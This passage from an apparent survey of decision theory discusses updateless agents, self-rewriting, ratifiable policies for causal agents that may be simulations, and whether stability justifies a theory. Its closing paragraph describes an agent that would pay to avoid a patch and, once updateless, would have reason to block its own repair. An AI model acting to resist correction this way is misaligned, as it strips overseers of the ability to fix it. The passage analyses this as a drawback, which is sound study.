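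This argument requires only a ranking that stays fixed, so it doesn't depend on logical suppositions and applies equally to updateless evidential and updateless causal agents. The logical reading covers more cases, because its ranking also takes account of predictions based on earlier copies of the code. It therefore has no cut-off date, unlike son of CDT, whose cut-off depends on when its parent happened to rewrite itself.

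The claim assumes that the ranking stays fixed and that other agents respond only to what the agent does or would do. The first assumption fails for a functional agent that conditions on what it sees. Such an agent takes both boxes when the boxes are transparent, so it would want to bind itself before looking. The second assumption would fail if someone paid a large prize to agents whose code did not contain functional decision theory. A functional agent would then have reason to delete that theory from its own code.

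The logical suppositions must also be well defined, and they are not yet. An agent learns by calculating as well as by observing, so to keep its ranking of policies fixed, it would have to judge them from a standpoint that ignores mathematical facts it has since worked out. Demski thinks it may be impossible to construct a suitable standpoint.

### Causal agents that may be simulations

A causal agent may have no reason to replace its theory if it is unsure whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the better choice if the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above about 0.1%. A causal agent that foresees having such doubts expects to take one box anyway, so it has no use for the $300,000 contract.

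To work out how far this extends, Cooper and colleagues in 2024 described each part of the world that depends on the agent by a function F, which takes the agent's policy and returns that part's policy. They call a policy *ratifiable* if a causal agent that expects to follow it sees no gain in doing anything else. Their main result is that if F is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or sharp corners, some beliefs about the agent's own location make the best policy ratifiable. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the policy, so the causal agent can match policy-level evidential choice. The result also requires that whatever depends on the agent randomises independently each time it acts.

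The beliefs can be strange. If F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients, the agent can suppose that the other party runs a fixed number of simulations of it. For other differentiable functions, it can still suppose that the other party simulates it, but the number of simulations and how the other party uses them may vary with the policy the agent expects to follow, though its acts don't cause this variation. The agent can also do without simulations by giving some credence to being the other party and assuming that its own act would shift the other party's behaviour in a particular way.

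Nor does the result guarantee that the agent will choose the best policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

and Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². She can model Theodora as running three simulations of her at each decision and usually following the majority. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she has credence 6/7 in being simulated. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability 0.88, worth about 2.19. The last is the best policy available and the second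 is the worst. A causal agent that already expects to follow the worst policy would find no fault with it.

If F has jumps, the best policy may not be ratifiable under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. The theory must assign some credence to being each exact copy that may exist, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

### Is stability a reason to accept a reading?

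Soares and Fallenstein treat instability as a defect. At time 1 and time 3 the causal agent has the same goal and faces the same game with its copy, but the theory recommends the rewrite at one time and recommends against it at the other. They conclude that a goal alone doesn't settle which act is best, and that an agent with a flawed way of supposing acts will not fix it by default. Instability also matters for prediction, because a capable agent that can rewrite itself is unlikely to keep a theory that recommends adopting another. Studying how causal agents behave may therefore reveal little about what such an agent will do a year later.

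A causal theorist can accept all this and still deny that causal decision theory is wrong. The predictor rewards a disposition, so an agent benefits from acquiring it, just as it would benefit from deleting functional decision theory from its code for a large enough prize. MacAskill's global causal theory judges acts and dispositions separately, so it can recommend both signing the contract and, for anyone who hasn't signed, taking both boxes. Defenders of the criterion can reply that only rewards for what an agent does or would do should count, which excludes the prize for deleting code but not Newcomb's problem. But causal theorists already dispute whether Newcomb's predictor rewards choices or something merely correlated with them, as Wells argued with the example of eye colour.

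Stability also can't be sufficient for a way of valuing policies to be right, because it is too easy to achieve. Any updateless agent with a fixed ranking is stable, and Arbital notes that every agent that son of CDT creates inherits the same cut-off. Two causal agents that rewrote themselves on different days can therefore both be stable and still disagree about a predictor who examined them on a day in between, though at most one of them can be right.

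Everitt, Leike and Hutter propose a different test: whether the agent wins. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as winning, and conclude that neither the causal nor the evidential theory is the final answer. DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) objects that we cannot choose a decision theory by this kind of test, because the theories disagree about what it means to perform better under uncertainty. DiGiovanni also argues that a strong intuition about what to do in a particular case is not itself a reason for doing it. For example, an advocate of functional decision theory reasons backwards if they adopt the view that an agent is an algorithm in order to support their conviction that twins should cooperate. That view of agents would have to be plausible on its own.

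The same objection applies when an agent concludes that its own theory is the best one to have. The agent used that theory to compare the alternatives, so the conclusion adds little support for the theory. The conclusion that another theory would be better to have is more informative, because the agent's theory then fails by its own standard. For the causal theory, this failure shows that its advice about acts can't also serve as its advice about which policy to have, but not that the advice about acts is mistaken.

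Stability also has a drawback for people who may need to correct an agent. The causal agent that would pay $49 million to avoid a patch already gives in to retro blackmail, and making it updateless would lock in that flaw. It would have no reason of its own to seek a repair and would still have a reason to block one.
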